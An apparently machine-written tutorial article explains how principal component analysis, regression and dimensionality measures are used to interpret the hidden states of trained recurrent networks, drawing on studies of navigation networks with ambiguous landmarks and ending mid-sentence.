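# Interpreting the hidden states of trained networks with principal component analysis and generalized linear models

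## Hidden states and task variables

Researchers use two statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and generalized linear models (GLMs), to study how a trained neural network's internal activity relates to the task it performs. PCA finds the directions along which the rows of a table of numbers differ most. A GLM predicts one column of a table from others.

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units connected by numerical weights. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a fixed function to produce its activation. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs come close to the right answers. Nobody decides in advance what the units between input and output represent. In a recurrent network, these internal units also feed back into one another, so their activations at one moment are part of their input at the next. The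 hidden state is the list of these units' activations at a single moment. Everything a simple recurrent network retains from earlier moments is in this list.

If a network has three internal units, each hidden state is a list of three numbers, such as (0.2, −0.7, 0.5), and can be plotted as a point in a three-dimensional space with one axis per unit. This space is called the state space. With 128 units it has 128 axes and can't be drawn, but two hidden states are still close together if their coordinates are nearly equal. During a trial, which is one episode of the task from start to finish, the point moves and traces a path.

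These paths do not have to fill the space. If a network's hidden state depended only on an animal's position on a circular track, every lap would trace the same closed loop, so all the states would lie on one curve, however many units the network had. Such a curve, or a similar surface, is called a manifold. If running speed also affected the state, the loop would widen into a band. The network in *Remapping in a recurrent neural network model of navigation and context inference* is close to this example. It tracks position on a circular track while inferring a context that changes from time to time, and its state moves between rings that are aligned with one another.

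### The data table

Position, speed and context are task variables, which are quantities the experimenter can name and measure. To relate them to the hidden state, the experimenter records activations in a table with one row per time step and one column per unit, then adds a column for each task variable. The four rows below are an invented example with two units, from a run past two landmarks at 0° and 120° on a circular track.

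| Time step | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Speed (m/s) | Position | Landmarks seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 310° | 0 |
| 30 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 22° | 1 |
| 55 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 237° | 2 |
| 80 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 235° | 2 |

The mean of unit 1 is 0.3. Its variance is the average squared distance from that mean: the deviations are −0.2, 0, 0 and 0.2, their squares add up to 0.08, and a quarter of that is 0.02. Unit 2 has the same mean and a variance of 0.05. (Many programs divide by the number of rows minus one, which makes no practical difference in a long table.)

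Covariance measures whether two columns move together. It is the average, over all rows, of the product of the two columns' deviations from their means. Here it is −0.03, so when unit 1 is above its mean, unit 2 tends to be below its own. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the two variances gives the correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is −0.95 here. For 128 units, the covariances fill a 128 × 128 matrix, with the variances on its diagonal.

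Linear regression predicts one column as a constant plus a weighted sum of others, with the weights that make the squared errors as small as possible. For unit 1 and speed, the best line is 0.12 + 0.24 × speed. It predicts 0.12, 0.24, 0.36 and 0.48, and the squared errors add up to 0.008. The explained variance, or R², compares that with the 0.08 that was there to begin with:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{0.008}{0.08} = 0.9$$

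"Explained" here means only "predicted". The number of landmarks seen happens to rise with speed in these rows, and a regression of unit 1 on that number alone gives an R² of 0.73. This value and the R² for speed add up to more than 1, so they cannot both be separate contributions.

Position on a circular track is usually entered as two predictor columns, the cosine and sine of the angle, because 359° and 1° are close together on the track but far apart as numbers.

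### A network that locates itself from identical landmarks

An animal can estimate its position by adding up its own movements, which is called path integration, but small errors accumulate. Landmarks can correct this drift, though Kanitscheider and Fiete (2017) point out in *Making our way through the world* that many of them are ambiguous. For example, seeing a door in a hallway with several doors isn't enough to tell which door it is. A good navigator therefore has to keep track of more than one possible position.

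Kanitscheider and Fiete (2016), in *Training recurrent networks to generate hypotheses*, put a simulated rat in two-dimensional rooms, where it had only noisy self-motion signals and occasional contact with featureless walls. Their network had 256 LSTM units, which have built-in gates for holding on to information, and it learned the task well from examples alone.

Voigts, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial reasoning via recurrent neural dynamics in mouse retrosplenial cortex*, trained a simpler network on a circular version of the problem. A simulated animal starts at a random, unknown point on a track of radius 0.5 m and runs for 10 seconds, or 100 time steps. Its velocity varies randomly, and it can run in either direction. At top speed, a lap takes two seconds. Each training trial used a new layout of two, three or four indistinguishable landmarks. Several of the later tests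 used a fixed layout of two landmarks a third of the circle apart. The animal detects a landmark only within about 9° of it, and after one encounter, the next counts only if it is with a different landmark.

The network receives 80 inputs at each step. Ten encode velocity, with random noise equivalent to about 1.8° of travel per step. If these errors are independent, they add up to roughly 18° over a full trial, so path integration becomes less accurate as the trial goes on. The other 70 inputs are active only when the animal encounters a landmark and for up to three steps afterwards. During that time they provide a slightly noisy map of all the landmark locations, but don't indicate which landmark the animal has reached.

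The hidden layer has 128 units, and its update rule fits on one line:

$$h_t = \tanh(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1} + b)$$

$x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_{t-1}$ is the previous hidden state, $W_x$ and $W_h$ are the weights on each, and $b$ contains one constant per unit. The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. A second set of weights maps the hidden state to the output, $o_t = \tanh(W_o h_t + b_o)$. The output layer has 70 units according to the paper's detailed methods (80 according to an overview in the same paper), each with its own preferred location on the circle. The training target is a smooth bump of activity centred on the true position, and the network's position estimate is the preferred location of the most active output unit. Voigts and colleagues adjusted all the weights by gradient descent on a million simulated trials to minimize the average squared difference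 between output and target.

### Why the second landmark settles it

In one layout, landmarks a and b are at 0° and 120°, measured counterclockwise. Voigts and colleagues divide each trial into phases by the number of landmarks the animal has met.

In the first phase, LM0, it has met none and could be anywhere. Any guess is off by 90° on average.

The first encounter begins LM1 and leaves two possible positions for the animal, 0° and 120°. Both shift as the animal moves, so after 60° of counterclockwise travel it is at either 60° or 180°. If the two are equally likely, picking one gives an error of 0° half the time and 120° the other half, for an average of 60°. Picking the midpoint, 120°, always gives an error of 60°, so the average is the same.

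The animal can work out which landmark it started from because the gaps between them differ. Going counterclockwise, it is 120° from a to b but 240° from b to a. If the animal meets a second landmark after 120° of travel, it must have started from a and is now at b. If it meets nothing at 120°, it must have started from b, so its position is clear before it reaches the second landmark. The second encounter begins LM2, in which one candidate position remains and the animal only has to keep it up to date. If the landmarks were exactly opposite each other, both gaps would be 180° and the animal could not use them to tell where it started.

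At the second encounter, the landmark input is the same whether the animal has reached a or b, apart from noise, and the velocity may be the same too. If the network still gives the right answer in both cases, then by the update equation the difference between its answers can only come from $h_{t-1}$. The hidden state of an accurate network must therefore contain information that distinguishes the two histories, though this argument does not determine what form that information takes.

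The network is accurate. Its performance is compared with that of a particle filter, an algorithm that approximates the best possible inference from noisy evidence by keeping a set of weighted guesses. The version in Voigts and colleagues' paper starts with 1,000 guesses scattered around the circle. At every step, it moves each guess by the measured velocity plus random jitter. At a landmark, it raises the weight of guesses near any landmark on the map and lowers the weight of the rest, which leaves two clusters after the first encounter. When a few guesses hold most of the weight, it redraws the set. An enhanced filter also deletes guesses that should have met a landmark but did not.

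The network performed as well as a near-optimal particle filter given the same noisy information, and clearly better than a simpler algorithm that keeps a single guess and resets it to the nearest landmark at each encounter. The simpler algorithm can settle on the wrong landmark and keeps no record of the alternative. During LM1, the trained network's output layer typically showed two bumps of activity, one for each candidate position. These two-bump states did not emerge when Voigts and colleagues supplied the identity of the landmarks as an extra input, which is good evidence that they are a response to the ambiguity and not a result of the architecture alone.

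Kanitscheider and Fiete's 2016 network had done comparably well on a harder problem. In a familiar room, its error fell over time much as a 1,000-particle filter's did. When the room could be any of 100 familiar ones, they found that the network performed comparably to a 10,000-particle filter.

### From brain recordings to artificial networks

The circular task simplifies an experiment in which Voigts and colleagues trained mice to find a water reward at one of two identical dots on the floor of a round arena. The dots were visible only from close up and never both at once, so a mouse had to work out from its own path which dot it had reached. During the task, electrodes recorded 50 to 90 neurons at a time in the retrosplenial cortex, a region that combines visual and spatial information.

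Neuroscientists had been relating recordings like these to task variables for decades. Their classic tool, the tuning curve, plots a neuron's average response against the value of one variable. It led to the discovery of place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular spot. But Kanitscheider and Fiete stress in their review that only a fraction of the cells in navigation areas have such clear tuning, and that many respond to several variables at once. Researchers also went beyond single neurons to study whole populations. *Ontic state recovery through prediction* (2026) cites two early landmarks: the reading of movement direction from motor cortex in 1986, and the reconstruction of an animal's position from place cells in 1998. The same paper notes that a recording may have many coordinates while the activity varies through only a few underlying variables. Looking for a few good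 directions in state space is useful in such cases.

Artificial networks are much easier to study in this way than brains. An electrode array records only a small sample of the neurons in a region, and an analyst has to estimate their firing rates by smoothing a series of brief pulses. In the circular-track network, the exact values of all 128 activations are available at every step. Runs are also repeatable because the update equation has no random term. The same starting state and inputs (including noise) always produce the same hidden states, whereas a mouse never repeats a trial exactly. An experimenter can therefore change one thing, such as when a landmark appears, and attribute any difference in the hidden states to that change.

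The experimenter can also overwrite the hidden state in the middle of a run. In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Hawes and Nolan (2026) held chosen components of a network's activity at fixed values and watched where a simulated animal stopped.

PCA finds the directions in state space along which the hidden states vary most, and shows how many of them are needed to account for most of the variation. It uses only the 128 columns of activations, without any reference to the task. Finding out whether the variation is related to position, speed, the number of landmarks seen or some mixture of them requires the task variables and a regression. Neither analysis shows whether the network uses what the analyst has found. For example, a unit could follow speed closely and still have no effect on the position estimate. Testing for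 an effect requires changing the hidden state and checking whether the estimate moves.

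## Principal components of a hidden state

Plotting the hidden states of a 128-unit network requires choosing two or three directions in state space. PCA chooses directions solely by how much the hidden states vary along them.

### From variance to eigenvectors

Let $h_t$ be the hidden state in row $t$ of a table with $n$ rows. Subtracting the average state $\bar h$ from each row gives the centred states $z_t = h_t - \bar h$. A direction is a vector $w$ of length 1 with one entry per unit. The weighted sum $w^\top z_t$ tells how far state $t$ lies from the average along that direction, and this number is the state's score. Scores average to zero, so their variance is just their mean square:

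$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_t (w^\top z_t)^2 = w^\top C w$$

$C$ is the covariance matrix of the units. The first principal component is the $w$ that makes this variance as large as possible. Its length has to stay at 1, because doubling $w$ would quadruple the variance without changing the direction. The usual way to maximize under such a constraint is to add a multiplier $\lambda$ and set the derivative of $w^\top C w - \lambda(w^\top w - 1)$ to zero. The result is

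$$C w = \lambda w$$

A vector that satisfies this equation is an eigenvector of $C$. The matrix only scales it, by a factor $\lambda$ called its eigenvalue. Multiplying both sides by $w^\top$ gives $w^\top C w = \lambda$, so the eigenvalue is the variance along that direction. The first component is therefore the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

The second component is the eigenvector with the second-largest eigenvalue, and it has the greatest variance among all directions perpendicular to the first. The procedure continues until there are as many components as units. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the units' variances, so component $k$ explains a fraction $\lambda_k / \sum_j \lambda_j$ of that total.

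The algorithm has three steps:

1. Centre: subtract the average state from every row. Without this step, the leading direction may simply point from the origin towards the average.
2. Decompose: compute $C$ and its eigenvectors, and sort them by eigenvalue.
3. Project: put the first few eigenvectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $V$ and compute $q_t = V^\top(h_t - \bar h)$, which gives the coordinates to plot.

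*Invariant-Measure Reasoners* (2026) uses this formula to plot the path of a recurrent network's hidden state as the network works on a single maze. Two components explain 77.0% of the variance across the run's 513 states (the initial state plus one for each of 512 updates).

Many programs skip the covariance matrix and apply a singular value decomposition to the centred table, as *Autonomous phase discovery* (2026) does for the internal representations of a trained encoder. The decomposition gives the same directions, along with singular values $\sigma_k$ whose squares, divided by $n$, are the eigenvalues. *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes using the covariance matrix as more efficient for long runs. With 128 units, that matrix is 128 × 128 however many time steps there are.

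The same paper explains when PCA recovers the right subspace. If a network's states lie exactly in a flat subspace, such as a plane, PCA finds it to within numerical accuracy. If the states also have Gaussian noise of equal variance in every direction perpendicular to the subspace, PCA cannot recover it exactly but still gives the maximum-likelihood estimate. A manifold that curves through many dimensions meets neither condition.

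### A case with two units

If two units each have a variance of 5 and their covariance is 4, multiplying the covariance matrix by (1, 1) gives (9, 9), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1), so the eigenvalues are 9 and 1. The first component, scaled to length 1, is (0.71, 0.71). It represents both units rising together and explains 9/10 of the variance. The second component is the difference between the units.

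Suppose a state is 3 above average on unit 1 and 1 above average on unit 2. Its scores on the two components are (3 + 1)/√2 = 2.83 and (3 − 1)/√2 = 1.41. The squares of the scores add up to 10, as do the squares of 3 and 1, because keeping every component changes the axes but not the state's distance from the average. The first component could equally be (−0.71, −0.71), so two programs can plot the same result as mirror images.

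Now multiply the activations of unit 2 by three. Its variance grows ninefold and the covariance threefold.

| Version | Covariance matrix | Eigenvalues | First component | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | [[5, 4], [4, 5]] | 9 and 1 | (0.71, 0.71) | 90% |
| Unit 2 tripled | [[5, 12], [12, 45]] | 48.3 and 1.7 | (0.27, 0.96) | 97% |
| Each unit scaled to variance 1 | [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]] | 1.8 and 0.2 | (0.71, 0.71) | 90% |

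The correlation between the units is 0.8 in all three rows. Tripling one unit's values doesn't change this correlation, but it makes the first component consist almost entirely of that unit and explain a larger share of the variance. A larger share of explained variance therefore doesn't show that PCA has found more structure.

### Choices that change the picture

Scaling every unit to a variance of 1 undoes the tripling, but it also inflates units that barely vary. In a tanh network, a unit that stays near +1 for the whole trial and varies by only a thousandth would count as much as one that swings from −1 to 1. As a compromise for recordings from motor cortex, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous brain-wide rotational dynamics constrain cue-evoked behavior*, divided each neuron's firing rate by its range plus 5 spikes per second. A neuron with a range of 50 spikes per second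 ends up with a range of 0.91, and one with a range of 1 ends up with 0.17, so neurons with small ranges gain relative weight but still count for less. Tanh units already share a common scale, which is a fair reason not to rescale them.

The analyst must also choose between the raw states and averages per condition, such as one average for every few degrees of track. Averaging removes noise, but it also removes any other variation that the condition labels don't capture, which may include the variation of interest. For example, an animal at 60° on the circular track that has met its first landmark but not its second may have come counterclockwise from landmark a or clockwise from landmark b. Averaging the two hidden states gives a midpoint that the network may never occupy.

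Fitting to condition averages rather than single trials made a large difference in Chen and colleagues' macaque data, which covered 2,295 reaches under 36 conditions. They used jPCA, which keeps the leading principal components (six here) and then searches for rotation within them. They found a plane in which the activity followed loops when they fitted jPCA to condition averages, but no coherent rotation when they fitted it to single trials. In one representative condition, the average rotation per trial was only 0.05 times its standard deviation across trials.

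The components also depend on how often each situation occurs in the table, because variance is an average over rows. Imagine a network whose states lie on two rings, one per context, each with a variance of 1 along both axes of its plane. The rings sit 4 units apart along a third axis. If a share $p$ of the rows comes from one context, the variance along the third axis is $p(1-p) \times 4^2$. With equal sampling this is 4, and context is the first component with 67% of the variance. If one context supplies only 5% of the rows, it is 0.76, and context becomes the third component with 28%, although the network is the same. On the circular track, a fast runner meets its second landmark early, so a set of fast trials contains more states from the last phase, LM2, and the axes shift towards the directions in which those states vary.

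Finally, the axes depend on which trials the analyst fits them to. Voigts and colleagues fitted theirs to training trials, which had random layouts of two to four landmarks, and then projected test trials with a fixed layout onto them. In *Autonomous phase discovery*, too, a reference set alone fixes the axes. This makes plots of different experiments comparable, but new states may vary in directions that the old ones did not. In the two-unit case, suppose the covariance in the new trials is −4 instead of 4. The old first component explained 90% of the variance in the old trials and explains only 10% in the new ones. If $C$ is the covariance matrix of the new states, and the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, the share that the chosen directions explain is

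$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(Q^\top C Q)}{\operatorname{tr}(C)}$$

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. A projection of new trials should come with this number.

### The circular-track network in three components

Voigts and colleagues kept three components of the 128 hidden units. In their plot, states from before the first landmark (LM0), between the first and second (LM1) and after the second (LM2) occupy distinct regions. The LM2 states form a ring, and the angle around the ring follows the network's position estimate.

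LM1 states fall into two groups according to which landmark the animal encounters next, with LM1a states leading to landmark a and LM1b states to landmark b. When an animal runs counterclockwise and the second landmark appears after the short gap of 120°, the state jumps from the LM1b region to the point on the ring that represents b. If no landmark appears there, the state moves on through the LM1a region until the landmark input arrives and sends it to the point for a. The two regions are well separated, and the same brief input moves the state to a different point depending on which region it is in.

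The update rule already implies that an accurate network must separate the two histories somewhere in its 128 dimensions. The projection shows that the separation is also large, since it appears in the three directions of greatest variance. It is less clear from the plot what distinguishes the regions. An animal in LM1a has usually run further since its first landmark than one in LM1b, so the regions could reflect distance from that landmark as much as a belief about which landmark it was. Voigts and colleagues report that units encode position relative to the last landmark during LM1, and encode position on the whole track more during LM2. A regression is needed to tell such variables apart.

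Voigts and colleagues computed the correlation between every pair of units in LM1 and again in LM2, and the two sets of values were correlated at 0.73. Units that rise and fall together in one phase mostly do so in the other. This is a good reason to plot both phases on the same axes, since axes that suit one phase are less likely to distort the other.

### Two rings and how well they line up

The network in *Remapping in a recurrent neural network model of navigation and context inference*, by Low, Giocomo and Williams, has 248 units and tracks position and which of two contexts applies. After training, it always reported the right context, and its position error averaged about 8° after 300 steps. The first three principal components of its hidden states explain about half the variance. Projected onto these components, the states form two rings, one per context, and position varies around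 both rings in the same way.

The task does not require the rings to line up. The output layer estimates position from two weighted sums of the 248 activations, one for the cosine of the angle and one for the sine. Changes to the hidden state in the remaining 246 dimensions do not affect either sum, so the second ring could be tilted or twisted in those dimensions without making the position estimate worse. Two rings that look parallel in a plot may be misaligned in dimensions that the plot omits, so Low and colleagues measured alignment in the full state space.

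Their measure comes from Procrustes analysis, a standard way of comparing shapes. They divided the track into 50 bins and averaged the hidden states in each bin, separately for each context. They then moved both rings to a common centre, scaled them to the same overall size and computed the root-mean-square distance between matching points, $E_{\text{obs}}$. Next they found the rotation that brings the rings as close together as possible, which leaves an error $E_{\text{best}}$, and compared both with the error after a random rotation, $E_{\text{rand}}$:

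$$\text{misalignment} = \frac{E_{\text{obs}} - E_{\text{best}}}{E_{\text{rand}} - E_{\text{best}}}$$

With invented errors of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.20, the score is 0.03/0.18, or about 0.17. A score of 0 means that no rotation could improve the match, and 1 means that the rings match no better than after a random rotation. The paper's methods define the score this way, but its figure legends put 1 at p = 0.25 of the shuffled distribution, which is stricter. Because the rings are centred and scaled, the distance between them and any difference in their size don't affect the score.

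In all 15 networks that Low and colleagues trained, the rings were more closely aligned than chance, but not perfectly. In a second test, they subtracted the average state on one ring from the average state on the other at each of the 50 positions. If the rings were perfectly stacked, these 50 difference vectors would be identical. In the example network they analysed, the vectors instead varied smoothly with position, within two dimensions. They were still much closer to identical than when the rings were randomly rotated within the dimensions that do not affect the position readout.

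The arrangement extends to harder tasks. With three contexts, there are three rings, and their centres form an equilateral triangle. Mouse recordings are less regular. In four sessions when the brain switched between three or four maps of one track, 13 of 18 pairs of maps were more aligned than expected by chance, and the five exceptions all came from one mouse.

Rings also appear in networks whose task is less obviously circular. In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, Jin and Jia (2025) trained an agent to find its way through random mazes on a 10 × 10 grid. The agent saw only the 3 × 3 cells around it. They often found ring-shaped clusters in PCA plots of its 128-unit hidden state, with neighbouring points belonging to similar directions of travel. They caution that such rings are "two-dimensional abstractions" and do not confirm that spatial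 features organize the whole state space.

There is a further reason for caution in how they collected the states. They fed the agent fixed sequences of observations over and over, or sent it back and forth through a maze, until it settled into a repeating cycle. A hidden state that repeats traces a closed loop whatever it represents, so the ring itself is weak evidence of a spatial code. The orderly arrangement of directions around it is better evidence. (Smooth data can also produce curves under PCA without any cycle in the task.)

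### What a flat picture hides

The squared distance between two hidden states is the sum of their squared score differences over all components, so leaving components out can shrink a distance but never increase it. The distance between two points in a plot of only some components is therefore a lower bound on their distance in state space, and points that coincide in the plot may be almost any distance apart. *FlowGRN* (2026), which uses PCA to plot paths through gene activity, similarly warns that projected paths stay continuous but distinct ones may overlap.

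The explained variance roughly indicates how far apart two states are likely to be when they overlap in a plot. In the maze solver, two components explain 77% of the variance. If the omitted components vary independently of the plotted ones, two states that land on the same spot are typically 48% (√0.23) as far apart as two states picked at random. With three components that explain half the variance, the figure is 71%. Most crossings in such a plot are artefacts of the projection.

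If a network has no internal noise, we can also test directly whether two paths that cross in a plot really met. Paths that reach the same hidden state and then receive the same inputs stay together, so if two paths cross and then separate under the same inputs, they never reached the same state.

A plot can also miss a difference that matters. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) examines COCONUT, a language model that works through intermediate steps in its hidden states instead of in words. In the first two components, the average paths of correct and incorrect answers coincide. The second component mostly separates early steps from late ones. The paper concludes that linear PCA cannot tell correct from incorrect paths in this model, but the plot supports that only for the two components shown. A component with less variance may still separate them.

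Colouring the background of a plot introduces another distortion. *Invariant-Measure Reasoners* takes a grid of 400 × 260 points in the plot, converts each one to a hidden state with the formula $\bar h + Vq$, and colours the point by the network's prediction for that state. The formula sets every omitted component to its average. The real states on the path have other values for those components, so the network's prediction for a real state may not match the colour beneath it. The paper also plots the predictions for the real states and warns that the background does not show the exact shape of the boundaries between predictions.

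When Low and colleagues trained their network on a space with two circular coordinates, the states for each context formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Each coordinate needs a cosine and a sine, so the torus spans four dimensions, and a three-dimensional plot can only approximate it.

Nonlinear methods such as t-SNE and UMAP can reveal curved or branching structure that PCA misses. However, *From Signals to Trajectories* (2026), a primer on brain recordings, advises comparing them with a linear baseline, because many do not preserve the order of events or the overall geometry in a directly readable form.

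Measuring distances between states is often more informative than plotting them. To test whether the mouse brain separates the two histories, Voigts and colleagues selected 133 trials in which the mice approached the second landmark along matching paths. They found that trials with different histories were further apart than trials with the same history. They measured these distances in a three-dimensional nonlinear embedding because the recordings were noisy. For an artificial network, one can make the same comparison in the full state space.

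### Comparing a plane with random planes

A plane may seem well chosen even though almost any other plane would show the same structure. For example, a flat ring in a 128-dimensional space projects to an ellipse on nearly every plane. A useful control is to compute the same statistic on many random planes and compare the chosen plane's value with theirs.

Chen and colleagues trained a recurrent network of 64 units to move its output as far as possible in the ten steps after a cue that came at a random time. They then ran it without a cue and used their own method, rotational component analysis (RCA), to look for the plane in which its activity rotated most consistently. They wanted to know whether the position of the network's activity in that plane just before a cue predicts how strongly the network responds.

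They simulated 20,000 trials and recorded the hidden state one step before the cue. For each plane, they scaled both coordinates to a variance of 1 so that differences in the spread of the states would not affect the comparison between planes. They averaged the response strength in each cell of a 15 × 15 grid and fitted a surface to the averages. The gradient, or slope, of that surface measures how much the response depends on position in the plane.

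The gradient in the RCA plane was 0.268, higher than in any of 1,000 random planes but close to the 0.254 in the plane of the first two principal components and the 0.255 in the jPCA plane. The comparison with random planes is therefore weak evidence that the rotation is special. Chen and colleagues say the methods probably find similar planes because a network trained on such a simple task has low-dimensional activity. In recordings from mice doing a similar task, the gradients differed more. RCA reached 0.151, near the top of 2,000 random planes, while PCA reached 0.050 and jPCA 0.078.

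Random planes are an easy standard to beat, because a random plane in a 64-dimensional space holds on average only 2/64, or 3%, of the variance. Drawing the planes from the span of the first ten or so components makes the test harder, because these planes contain much of the variance. On the circular track, a suitable statistic would be the distance between the average LM1a and LM1b states, divided by the spread within each group. If most planes in that span separated the two histories as well as the published projection does, the separation would be a property of the network's activity in general rather than of the published axes.

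## How many dimensions a hidden state has

The hidden states of a 128-unit network usually fill only a small part of their 128-dimensional state space. Researchers measure how small in at least three ways, and often call each result "the dimensionality". The first is the number of principal components needed to explain a set share of the variance. The second, the participation ratio, measures how evenly the variance is spread over the components. The third, the intrinsic dimension, is the number of coordinates needed to locate a state on the manifold that the hidden states occupy. These three numbers can differ several-fold for the same network.

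### Three definitions

Let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_N$ be the variances along the principal components of a network with $N$ units. The number of components needed for a share $\alpha$ of the variance is

$$K_\alpha = \min\Big\{K : \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\lambda_k} \ge \alpha\Big\}$$

Typical choices for $\alpha$ are 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, and nothing in the data favours one over another. The participation ratio avoids the choice:

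$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

The participation ratio equals $D$ if $D$ components have equal variance and the rest have none. Very small extra components barely change it. For the two-unit example with eigenvalues 9 and 1, it is 100/82, or about 1.2.

Neither formula takes account of how the states are arranged. The intrinsic dimension of a closed loop is 1 and that of a torus is 2, however much they bend. A classic way to estimate it is the correlation dimension, which depends on how the number of neighbours grows with distance. Let $C(r)$ be the fraction of all pairs of states that are less than $r$ apart. On a curve, doubling a small $r$ doubles the number of neighbours, and on a surface it quadruples it. In general,

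$$C(r) \propto r^D \quad \text{for small } r$$

so $D$ is the slope of $\log C(r)$ plotted against $\log r$. If doubling the radius takes the average number of neighbours from 10 to 80, then $D = \log_2 8 = 3$.

### One variable, many components

Suppose a noiseless network encodes only position on a circular track. Each unit responds most strongly at its own preferred position, and its response falls off on either side as a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma = 30°$. The preferred positions are evenly spaced around the circle. The hidden states form a closed loop, so their intrinsic dimension is 1.

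The covariance between two units depends only on the angle between their preferred positions, so each row of the covariance matrix is the row above it shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a matrix are sines and cosines, and its eigenvalues are the Fourier coefficients of a row, meaning the strengths of the waves that add up to it. De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, worked these out for Gaussian tuning. With $\sigma$ in radians, the result is

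$$\lambda_k \propto e^{-k^2\sigma^2}, \qquad k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$$

Each $k$ has two components, one for the cosine and one for the sine of $k$ times the position angle. (De and Chaudhuri express $\sigma$ as a fraction of the circle, which puts a factor of $4\pi^2$ in the exponent. They also don't subtract the average state, which adds a component with $k = 0$.) Here $\sigma$ is 0.524 and $\sigma^2$ is 0.274.

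| $k$ | $e^{-k^2\sigma^2}$ | Share of variance for the pair | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.760 | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| 2 | 0.334 | 28.0% | 91.8% |
| 3 | 0.085 | 7.1% | 98.9% |
| 4 | 0.012 | 1.0% | 99.9% |

The first two components explain about 64% of the variance, the first four explain 92% and the first six explain 99%. The eigenvalues sum to 2.385 and their squares sum to 1.394, so the participation ratio is 2.385²/1.394, or about 4.1.

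The states form a perfect circle in the plane of the first two components. They also form circles in the plane of components three and four and the plane of components five and six, but the state goes around these circles two and three times, respectively, for each lap of the first. The angle in the first plane determines the scores on all the later components, so the third component is not a second variable, though it could look like one when viewed alone.

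Narrower tuning makes the mismatch worse:

| Tuning width $\sigma$ | Variance in two components | Components for 95% | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 96% | 2 | 2.1 |
| 30° | 64% | 5 | 4.1 |
| 15° | 32% | 10 | 8.8 |
| 7.5° | 16% | 21 | 18.3 |

Once tuning is narrow, halving its width roughly doubles both counts. With narrow tuning, a short step along the track replaces most of the active units with others, so the loop becomes longer relative to its distance from the centre and has to bend into more directions to fit. *Encoding of interdependent features of head direction and angular head velocity* sorts 77 units of a trained recurrent network by tuning width into seven groups of 11. It reports that the narrower a group's tuning, the higher its effective dimensionality and the longer the path its states traced.

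De and Chaudhuri proved that for Gaussian tuning, the number of components grows at least exponentially with the number of variables. For eight variables, even broad tuning requires more than 600,000 components to explain 95% of the variance, if there are enough units. They consider the overestimate tolerable for a single broadly tuned variable such as head direction.

### Shuffled spectra as a cut-off

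Instead of fixing a share of the variance, an analyst can ask which components are larger than they would be if the units were unrelated. This method is called parallel analysis:

1. Shuffle each unit's column of the data table independently. Every unit keeps its values, but the relationships between units disappear.
2. Compute the eigenvalues of the shuffled table.
3. Repeat many times and take a high percentile of these eigenvalues, usually the 95th, as the cut-off.
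4. Count the original eigenvalues above the cut-off.

If the ring has 128 units and the table is long, each shuffled eigenvalue is close to 1/128 of the total variance, or 0.8%. Each component with $k = 3$ holds 3.6% and passes, while each one with $k = 4$ holds 0.5% and fails, so one variable produces six significant components. With 1,000 units, the cut-off drops to between 0.1% and 0.2%, and eight components pass. "Significant" means only that a component reflects some relationship between units. Slowly varying signals often correlate by chance, and shuffling time steps destroys this smoothness, so the cut-off also tends to be too low.

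Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, found a similar gap in networks they had trained. One network with 256 recurrent units had to respond in the direction of a stimulus as soon as it appeared. Its states start near a single point and spread out towards a ring of end states, one for each direction, so they lie on a surface shaped like a cone. Two coordinates, time within the trial and response angle, are enough to describe this surface. But the cone is tilted and bent through further dimensions, so parallel analysis gave 7 dimensions.

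The participation ratio can also be too low. The first component of this network, which roughly follows time within the trial, holds 64% of the variance, so the participation ratio can be at most 1/0.64², or 2.4. This happens to be close to the right answer. In some other networks trained on the same task, the ratio was close to 1, fewer than the two variables needed. Fadanni and colleagues found no correlation between the participation ratio and their own estimate of intrinsic dimension across the tasks they studied.

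### Choosing the radius

The correlation dimension of the tuned ring is 1, but only if the radius is small. The squared distance between two states that are an angle $\delta$ apart on the track is proportional to

$$1 - e^{-\delta^2/4\sigma^2}$$

The distance between two states grows with $\delta$ at first and levels off beyond about $3\sigma$. Most pairs of states on the ring are therefore almost equally far apart, and the number of neighbours rises steeply as the radius approaches that common distance. The slope of the log-log plot is about 1.06 at a third of the maximum distance, 1.4 at 71%, and 4.0 at 95%. Fitting the slope at 95% would therefore give a dimension of four, although the ring is a one-dimensional curve.

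At very small radii, the estimated dimension is too high because noise dominates and scatters states in every direction. For the cone-shaped manifold, an estimator that uses only each state's two nearest neighbours gave 7.0. After Fadanni and colleagues thinned out the data, which increases the distance between neighbours, it gave 2.05. Their own method estimates the dimension within many neighbourhoods of different sizes, discards those that are visibly curved or fit poorly, and takes the most common value. It gave 2.35.

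Estimating the correlation dimension from neighbour counts also requires enough hidden states. In a 10-dimensional set, increasing a ball's radius tenfold multiplies the number of neighbours by ten billion. The amount of data required grows exponentially with the dimension, and too little data makes the estimate too low.

### How samples and noise bias the participation ratio

The participation ratio needs less data, but it is still biased. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derived an approximate rule for $n$ rows and $N$ recorded units, which holds when all the quantities are large:

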